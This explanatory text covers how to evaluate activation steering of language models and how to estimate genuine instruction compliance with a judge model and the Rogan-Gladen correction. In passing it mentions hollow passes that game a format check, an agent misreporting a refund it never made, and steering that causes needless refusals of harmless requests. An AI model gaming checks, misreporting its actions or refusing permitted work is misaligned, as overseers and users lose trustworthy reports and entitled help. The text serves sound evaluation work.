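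The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. Frugal responses probably contain "cheap" and "save" more often than other responses, so part of the vector may just make those words more likely. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sets can also differ in length, syntax or format, and that the vector may encode these differences instead of the concept.

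Early researchers often measured steering by its effect on vocabulary. PPLM (2019) steered toward a list of topic words. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, which introduced Activation Addition in 2023, used the number of wedding-related words in the output as one measure of steering toward weddings. This count is easy to compute and shows whether the vector has any effect, but an output that repeated "wedding" up to the length limit would get the highest score.

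### Three scores instead of a word count

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) replaced the word count with a judge model and tested steering on a much larger scale. They steered two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it.

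The steered model answered ten ordinary requests for each concept, at 14 different strengths. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each response from 0 to 2 in three separate calls. Five of the requests were used to choose the best strength, and the other five were used for the score.

| Score | What the judge receives | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept and the response | How clearly and naturally the response includes the concept |
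| Instruction | The request and the response | Whether the response is related to the request |
| Fluency | The response alone | Whether the text reads naturally |

The overall score for a response is the harmonic mean of the three:

Overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. The table compares this with a plain average.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | A response that might get these scores | Plain average | Overall |
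|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | A good answer that includes the concept naturally | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1, 2, 2 | A good answer with an awkward mention of the concept | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 2, 0, 0 | The concept's words in a meaningless string | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2 | A good answer without the concept | 1.33 | 0 |

A plain average would give the meaningless string a third of the maximum score, while the harmonic mean gives it zero. But the harmonic mean also gives zero to the good answer in the last row, which is what a model writes when the vector is too weak to have an effect. An evaluator therefore needs the three separate scores to tell a weak vector from one that ruins the text.

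Wu and colleagues first tried using a single prompt to have the judge rate the response given both the request and the concept, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because fragments that relate to both the concept and the request could otherwise score well even if they make no sense to a person.

### Prompting beats steering

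Wu and colleagues compared twelve methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). The table shows the average overall scores of six of them.

| Method | How it adds the concept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A trained edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small trained addition to the model's weights | 0.615 |
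| ReFT-r1 | A single trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The subtraction described above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A vector from a catalogue of features | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many separate features, which a language model then labels. Its vectors had attracted a lot of interest because nobody has to write examples for each concept.

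A response's overall score is 0 if any of its three scores is zero, and between 1 and 2 otherwise. Difference in means averaged 0.239, so between 12% and 24% of its responses had no zeros, compared with between 45% and 89% for prompting.

Prompting won partly because the prompts directly targeted what the concept score measures. The language model that wrote them was told to make sure that responses referred to the concept, even if the reference seemed out of context.

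A high instruction score also doesn't mean that the model followed the instruction well, because the judge rates only whether the response is on the same topic, regardless of how informative it is. In one example, the request was to explain natural selection, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder steered the model toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The response began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' energy and enthusiasm, as if natural selection were an event. It explained almost nothing about evolution, but it scored 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

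Wu and colleagues also used the same benchmark to test whether methods could detect a concept in existing text, and the results suggest that vocabulary alone can reveal a lot. A classifier that only counted words ranked a text with the concept above one without it 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.2% for difference in means. The test even included texts that used a related word in a different sense. Language models wrote these examples, which may have made the words more predictable than in human writing.

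### How far to trust the ratings

Human ratings suggest that the three scores are not equally reliable. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers rated 1,200 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with a judge model was sufficient for the concept and fluency scores but less satisfactory for the instruction score. In 176 cases, they rated the output as only weakly related to the request, while the judge rated it as strongly related. A judge that is lenient about relevance will miss some responses that steering has pushed off the subject.

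Concept ratings can be more consistent when the concepts are clear. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge's concept scores correlated at 0.87 with human ratings on 432 samples, and agreement was highest for the most specific concepts. However, no rater could score some concepts well. The human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) leaves out concepts such as punctuation marks, because a text full of commas could mean that steering worked or that the text had become incoherent.

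### A challenge to the ranking

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) argued that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. If a feature labeled "business terms" responds only to something narrower, steering with it will get a low concept score even if its effect is strong and consistent.

They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the best 50 matches from each site and steered Gemma-2-9B with them, choosing a separate steering strength for each feature.

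On several sites, the chosen features scored about as well as the LoRA result in the original benchmark, but still below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the original descriptions. Part of the gain over AxBench's published figures may therefore come from easier concepts. But easier labels alone would not explain why the gap between steering and prompting on the concept score mostly closed. The results support the claim that bad labels had held sparse autoencoders back, though they don't show that steering controls a model better than prompting does.

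Jørgensen and Hansen also found outputs that matched the target topic but received a concept score of 0. So a judge can make the opposite mistake to a word count and reject text that does express the concept. To address this, the judge's instructions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) state that a response may express the concept without using the words of its label.

### Separating the word from its meaning

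AutoLexSteer tests steering between closely related words, where a mention is especially misleading. One of its vectors steers the model from "treasury" to "bank". Wang and colleagues built this vector from lists of clues that suggest each word without naming it, such as "teller" and "account" for "bank" and "bonds" and "reserve" for "treasury".

The judge sees the original and steered continuations side by side. Its instructions are to look for a real shift in meaning and not to reward the steered text "merely for mentioning the target word once". The table shows how the model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" under three conditions.

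| Condition | Continuation |
|---|---|
| No steering | "treasury for safekeeping" |
| A vector made from the input embeddings of the two words | "bank of the river, away from the rising flood" |
| The vector made from clues | "bank for safekeeping" |

A search for "bank" would count both steered continuations as successes, although the first is about a river. On prompts that would normally lead to the original word, the clue vectors averaged 0.66 out of 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the embedding vectors averaged 0.21. On unrelated prompts, the clue vectors averaged 0.18, so they rarely forced the target word where it didn't belong. When the researchers reduced the scores on 200 items to success or failure, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 87% of the time.

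Even so, "bank for safekeeping" differs from the unsteered text by just one word. The new word makes sense in context, but the continuation is too short to show whether anything else would change. Longer examples give better evidence. In a sentence about a couple opening a joint account, steering with a vector averaged over five such word pairs changed both the noun and the details that followed. The unsteered version had "lender account", followed by borrowing terms and repayment schedules, while the steered version had "bank account", followed by online access and a debit card.

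### One animal or many

A steering vector can also be very narrow even when every response expresses the concept correctly. If a researcher steers a model toward animals and every response mentions a cat, each one can get full marks for the concept, so the researcher has to compare the responses to notice the problem.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, therefore added a diversity score. They steered four models toward six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week, and used a language model to list every animal or country in the outputs. The score uses entropy, a standard measure of how evenly items are spread:

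entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is item i's share of the mentions. The entropy is 0 if every mention is of a cat, and highest when mentions are spread evenly over many animals. Appapogu and colleagues calculate it once for individual animals and once for categories such as mammals and birds, scale each result to run from 0 to 1, and add the two. Outputs that alternate between cats and dogs would score above 0 for individual animals but 0 for categories, because both are mammals.

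The researchers found that the usual method of adding a single vector often narrowed the outputs to a few examples of the concept. They instead moved the model's activations partway toward points sampled from a region that represents the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, the best version of this method scored 1.64 for the concept and 1.53 for diversity, while prompting scored 0.67 and 0.90. Prompting generally did better than steering on larger models.

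The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of diversity and the three AxBench scores. Diversity is measured across a set of responses, so the other three scores have to be averaged across the set too. As a result, a zero on one response no longer makes the overall score zero. Suppose one response scores 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives each an overall score of 0. But the averages are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither response both included the concept and addressed the request. An evaluator who uses a diversity score should report it alongside the share of individual responses that succeeded.

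### What else the vector changes

AxBench measures damage only within the steered responses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built SteerScope to look for damage elsewhere, such as in the model's knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They ran 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and calculated each side effect as a loss:

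Side effect = (unsteered model's score) − (steered model's score)

A positive result means steering made the model worse. The table shows how four methods changed Gemma-2-2B's responses to English prompts, on AxBench's scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
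| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR, a recent method that learns how strongly to steer each token, beats prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, they found that on both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. This average weights every side effect equally. A developer whose product never does mathematics could reasonably weight them differently and might prefer A-PSR.

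Steering can also do more damage to relevance and fluency while the concept score stays the same, so an evaluator who tracks only the concept would miss it. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the gain in concept score from difference in means stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

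### How strength affects the result

Most of these trade-offs depend on the steering strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge put each response into one of three groups. In their example, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the vector is meant to add emojis.

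| Outcome | Response |
|---|---|
| Understeered | An explanation with no emojis |
| Successful | An explanation with emojis |
| Oversteered | A row of emojis and no explanation |

The last two would pass a check for emojis. As steering strength increased, understeering became less common and oversteering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Fan and colleagues left out cases where the unsteered response already expressed the concept, so the successes they counted came from steering.

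Averaged over all tested strengths, steering succeeded between 11% and 23% of the time, depending on the model and method. Success would be higher with the best strength for each concept, but that strength varied widely between concepts. Steering was less successful with emojis, capital letters and other surface features (7% to 15%) than with personas, topics and overall style (13% to 27%). This is some evidence that steering changes more than the surface of a text, although a judge may also accept a loosely expressed persona more easily than a missing emoji.

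Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same rise and fall in trait expression when they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from personality traits to imitations of famous scientists. Coherence and relevance, however, fell steadily as the steering strength increased, so both had already dropped at the strength that produced the most of a trait.

On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, slightly higher than the 87.9 for prompting the same model. But across all the behaviors, steered responses averaged only 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Many steered responses displayed the trait instead of addressing the question. These averages cover all trials, so they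 may overstate how much relevance and coherence would fall at a carefully chosen steering strength.

A method can look good or bad depending on the steering strength, so an evaluator should plot the concept score, relevance and fluency over a range of strengths. To report one number, the evaluator should choose the strength using separate prompts, as Wu and colleagues did.

### Testing choices as well as descriptions

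Many of AxBench's concepts involve only word choice. A vector for "references to rental services" works if the text refers to rental services. But people who steer a model toward frugality, caution or honesty usually want it to make different decisions. A high concept score for frugality shows that the text sounds frugal, but not whether the model would pick the gym over the theatre.

An evaluator can test this with choices that don't contain the trait's vocabulary. The committee's prompt might describe a theatre for $5,000 and a gym for $300, with no mention of saving or budgets, and ask the model to book one. The evaluator then compares the frugality vector with a meaningless vector of the same strength:

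Effect on choices = (rate of choosing the gym with the frugality vector) − (rate with the meaningless vector)

The meaningless vector matters because any large change to the activations may affect what a model chooses. Yang and colleagues made one for SteerScope by dividing the training examples at random before subtracting the averages. Half of the prompts should list the gym first, in case the model favors the first option. Some should describe an event that won't fit in the gym, since a vector that makes the model choose the cheapest option even then isn't making it sensibly frugal.

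Suppose the frugality vector raises the share of plans that mention saving money from 20% to 90%, but the model books the gym 52% of the time with that vector and 50% with the meaningless one. The vector has changed how the model writes about money, but there is little evidence that it has affected spending decisions.

Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward refusal and honesty. They gave the model harmful requests that it should decline and misleading claims that it should correct. The judge rated whether the model actually refused, so a response that merely discussed refusal would not count. On the 0 to 2 scale, the average refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66, and the average honesty score from 0.39 to 1.54.

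The tests also included harmless requests, such as writing a short resignation letter, and reasonable opinions that the model had no reason to dispute. On these prompts, the refusal score rose only from 0.08 to 0.28 and the honesty score only from 0.12 to 0.30, so the model had not simply started refusing and disagreeing with everything. An older steering method reached 0.58 for refusal and 0.62 for honesty on the same prompts, so it caused more needless refusals and disagreements.

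A model refuses a request or corrects a claim by writing, so a judge can observe either one in the text. Testing whether the honesty vector would also stop an agent from reporting a refund it never made would require steering the agent and comparing its report with the company's database.

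## Estimating genuine compliance: a worked evaluation

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails and tells it, "End every reply with a line that starts 'Next step:' and tells the customer what to do." The shop wants to know how often the model obeys. The shop and its numbers are invented, but the methods and the studies cited are real.

### Deciding what to measure

Before collecting any replies, the evaluator establishes the line's purpose, which is to let customers act without writing back. "Next step: Please follow the appropriate procedure" would therefore be a hollow pass. So would "Next step: Send the coat back for a refund" if the customer bought the coat in a sale and the shop doesn't refund sale items.

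| What the reply must do | Measure |
|---|---|
| End with a line that starts "Next step:" | Verifier |
| Name a specific action in that line | Judge model |
| Choose an action that the shop's policy allows | Judge model, with the policy and the order in its prompt |
| Answer the customer's email | Judge model, without the instruction about the last line |

The judge accepts a reply only if the answer to all three of its questions is yes. People will label some replies by the same rules, so the evaluator first writes the rules down and tries them on a few dozen replies. Small changes to such rules can greatly affect the results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs that passed a weak set of tests but failed a stricter one. As the researchers revised their written rules, the share they classified as genuinely wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%.

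### Correcting the judge's count

The model answers 1,000 emails. The verifier passes 800 of the replies, and the judge accepts 640 of those. To find out how often the judge is wrong, people label a random sample of 220 of the 800 replies without seeing its verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Hollow | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Total** | 176 | 44 | 220 |

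The judge's sensitivity is the share of genuine passes it accepts, 152 of 160, or 95%. Its specificity is the share of hollow passes it rejects, 36 of 60, or 60%. The replies it accepts are therefore a mixture of most of the genuine passes and 40% of the hollow ones. If g is the share of passes that are genuine:

observed rate = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)

The observed rate is 640 ÷ 800, or 0.80, so 0.80 = 0.95g + 0.40(1 − g). Solving the general equation for g gives the correction:

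g = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73%. About 582 of the 800 passes are genuine and 218 are hollow. As a check, 95% of 582 is 553 and 40% of 218 is 87, which add up to the 640 replies the judge accepted.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to judge models and shows that a judge's raw score can be too high or too low. The raw score from the shop's judge is too high if fewer than 89% of passes are genuine, and too low if more are.

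### Auditing the failures

The figure of 582 excludes any replies that the verifier wrongly failed. To look for these, people read a random 50 of the 200 failures. Thirteen of the 50 answer the email and give a clear, correct next step. Ten of these have the label in bold type, which the verifier doesn't recognize, and the other three have no label.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines an instruction and its verifier as mismatched if the verifier checks something the instruction doesn't specify or rejects a solution the instruction permits. This definition helps decide which of these to count. The shop didn't rule out bold type, and customers see the same words, so the ten replies count as compliant. The three without the label still fail because the shop asked for it.

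The decision would be harder if the shop's software searched for the exact label and then copied the line into a text message. The software could not use the bold replies, but nothing in the model's input indicated that. The evaluator should then add "in plain text" to the instruction and run the test again.

Ten of 50 is 20%, which suggests about 40 false failures among the 200. Subtracting the hollow passes and adding the false failures gives 800 − 218 + 40 = 622 compliant replies, or 62%, compared with the verifier's 80%.

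A verifier's main problem can be false failures, where it rejects correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a review of the tests for rebuilding old software that found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that rule-based checkers for math answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while tests of computer programs often accept wrong ones. Because a verifier may err in either direction, a sample of both passes and failures is worth checking.

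Several attempts that fail in the same way are a good place to start looking for a faulty test. In *SETA* (2026), five attempts to write a script all failed the same two tests, which required four exact names or values that the instruction never gave. But identical failures don't prove that the test is wrong, because five runs can also share the same mistaken convention, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* warns.

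### How much the human sample matters

Another random sample of 220 passes would probably give slightly different error rates, and therefore a different estimate. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate as:

[r(1 − r) ÷ n + (1 − g)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + g² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here r is the observed rate among n passes, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of genuine and hollow passes in the human sample. For the shop, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 82% of passes, or 509 to 655 replies. The formula assumes that the labeled replies are separate from the 800, so it somewhat overstates the uncertainty when some of them come from the 800.

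The 60 hollow passes add almost twice as much to the variance as the 160 genuine ones, so labeling more hollow passes would reduce the variance most. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a small sample causing large uncertainty. Twelve of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for misclassification lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with almost no infections. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's specificity from only 32 people.

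The evaluator could also ignore the judge. People found 160 of the 220 passes genuine, which is also 73%, with a margin of 5.9 points instead of 9.1. The correction therefore makes the estimate less precise than the human labels it depends on. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is accurate enough to avoid this, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of responses. The shop's judge isn't accurate enough, and neither were any of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

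There is a better way to use the same labels. In the human sample, 152 of the 176 replies the judge accepted were genuine (86.4%), as were 8 of the 44 it rejected (18.2%). Applying these shares to all 800 passes gives:

640 × 0.864 + 160 × 0.182 = 582

The margin is now 5.0 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no standard method has lower variance than this one in large samples when people label a random part of the same data. In the paper's test on real votes comparing chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the data, the 90% intervals from this and two equivalent methods were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

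The table shows the shop's 95% margins, in percentage points of passes, for different sample sizes.

| Passes labeled by people | Rogan–Gladen correction | Human labels alone | Labels and judge combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | ±16.0 | ±11.8 | ±9.5 |
| 110 | ±11.9 | ±8.3 | ±6.8 |
| 220 | ±9.1 | ±5.9 | ±5.0 |
| 440 | ±7.4 | ±4.2 | ±3.8 |

With 220 labels, using the judge improves precision about as much as labeling another 80 replies would. Whether the judge is worth using depends on the cost of people's time. All three methods give 73% only because the judge happened to accept 80% of the sample, the same share as in the full set. In practice, the estimates would usually differ a little.

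The combined method and the audit of 50 failures give an interval of about 57% to 67% for the overall compliance rate of 62%, assuming the replies are independent. If the model had answered 200 emails five times each, replies to the same email would tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator could then draw emails at random with replacement, each with all its replies, and recalculate the estimate thousands of times to see how much it varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 82 scientific papers, after applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to a judge that decided whether two review comments were similar.

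### When the correction breaks down

The combined method needs a random sample of the replies under test. If the shop reuses labels from last month, when more of the passes were hollow, the share of accepted replies that are genuine will have changed, which biases the combined estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, which still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

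A judge's error rates may change when the model being judged changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can distort a comparison between models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. A method that combined the judge with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

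A weak judge also makes the correction unstable. If a judge accepted 95% of genuine passes and 90% of hollow ones, the denominator would be only 0.05, and a one-point error in the observed rate would move the estimate by 20 points, compared with 1.8 points for the shop's judge. If a judge accepts both kinds equally often, the denominator is zero and its verdicts carry no information about the true rate.

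The formula can give an impossible result. If the shop's judge had accepted only 300 of the 800 passes, the estimate would be −4.5%. A judge that accepts 40% of hollow passes should accept about 320 even if every pass is hollow, so a count as low as 300 suggests that the error rates don't apply to these replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge that looked for defects in the work of customer-facing agents. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them.

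The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. If people disagree about whether "Contact us if the problem continues" is a specific action, the judge's measured errors partly reflect that disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends comparing how well the judge agrees with a group of people to how well one person agrees with that group. For the shop, two people could label each reply independently and then discuss any disagreements.

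### Three ways to combine the measures

Suppose the judge also grades the 200 failures, ignoring the missing or altered label, and accepts 110 of them. In total, it has accepted 750 of the 1,000 replies. The table compares this model with a second invented one.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | 80% | 95% |
| Judge accepts | 75% | 60% |
| Both accept | 64% | 57% |
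| Average of the first two rates | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The average is the least useful of these figures. Both models get the same average, although the first fails on format almost as often as on advice, and the second rarely fails on format but often fails on advice. A hollow pass also gets half credit, the same as a helpful reply with no label. Taking the harmonic mean of each reply's two scores would avoid this, but with yes-or-no verdicts that is the same as requiring the reply to pass both checks.

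Requiring both fits the shop's definition, because a reply needs the label and good advice. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs, uses a similar rule. A candidate must meet every condition, including minimum scores and a limit on false alarms, and a missing verdict from the judge can't count as a pass.

But this rule keeps the errors of both measures. For the first model, it counts 640 replies as compliant, close to the corrected estimate of 622, because its errors happen to largely cancel. It includes about 87 hollow passes and leaves out about 29 genuine passes and 40 false failures, so it misjudges about 156 replies. With another model, the errors might not cancel.

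Reporting the rates separately shows what to fix, but rates of 80% and 75% could mean that anywhere from 55% to 75% of replies satisfy both criteria. The shop should therefore publish both rates along with the corrected estimate of 62%. When deciding whether to send an individual reply, the shop should require it to satisfy both criteria, because the corrected estimate is an average and can't show which replies are hollow.

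### What to report

The choice of judge can matter more than chance variation in its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time when it repeated a judgment at a setting that allows random variation, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Language matters too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that some had tested their judge only in English before using it in other languages. Its checklist and Fiedler's cover many of the details that a reader needs to assess a result like the shop's:

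- the exact signal, its purpose, and the written rules for genuine compliance, including any later changes
- the verifier's code and the raw counts (800 of 1,000 passed, and the judge accepted 640 of those)
- the judge's name, version, prompt and settings, and the number of times it graded each reply
- who labeled the human sample, how the evaluator chose it, which languages it covers, and how often the labelers disagreed
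- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model tested, with counts (152 of 160 and 36 of 60)
- the method of correction, and whether the labels came from the same replies
- the number of failures people read (50), and the reasons for counting any as compliant
- the final estimate and its interval (62%, from 57% to 67%), with the sources of uncertainty that the interval includes
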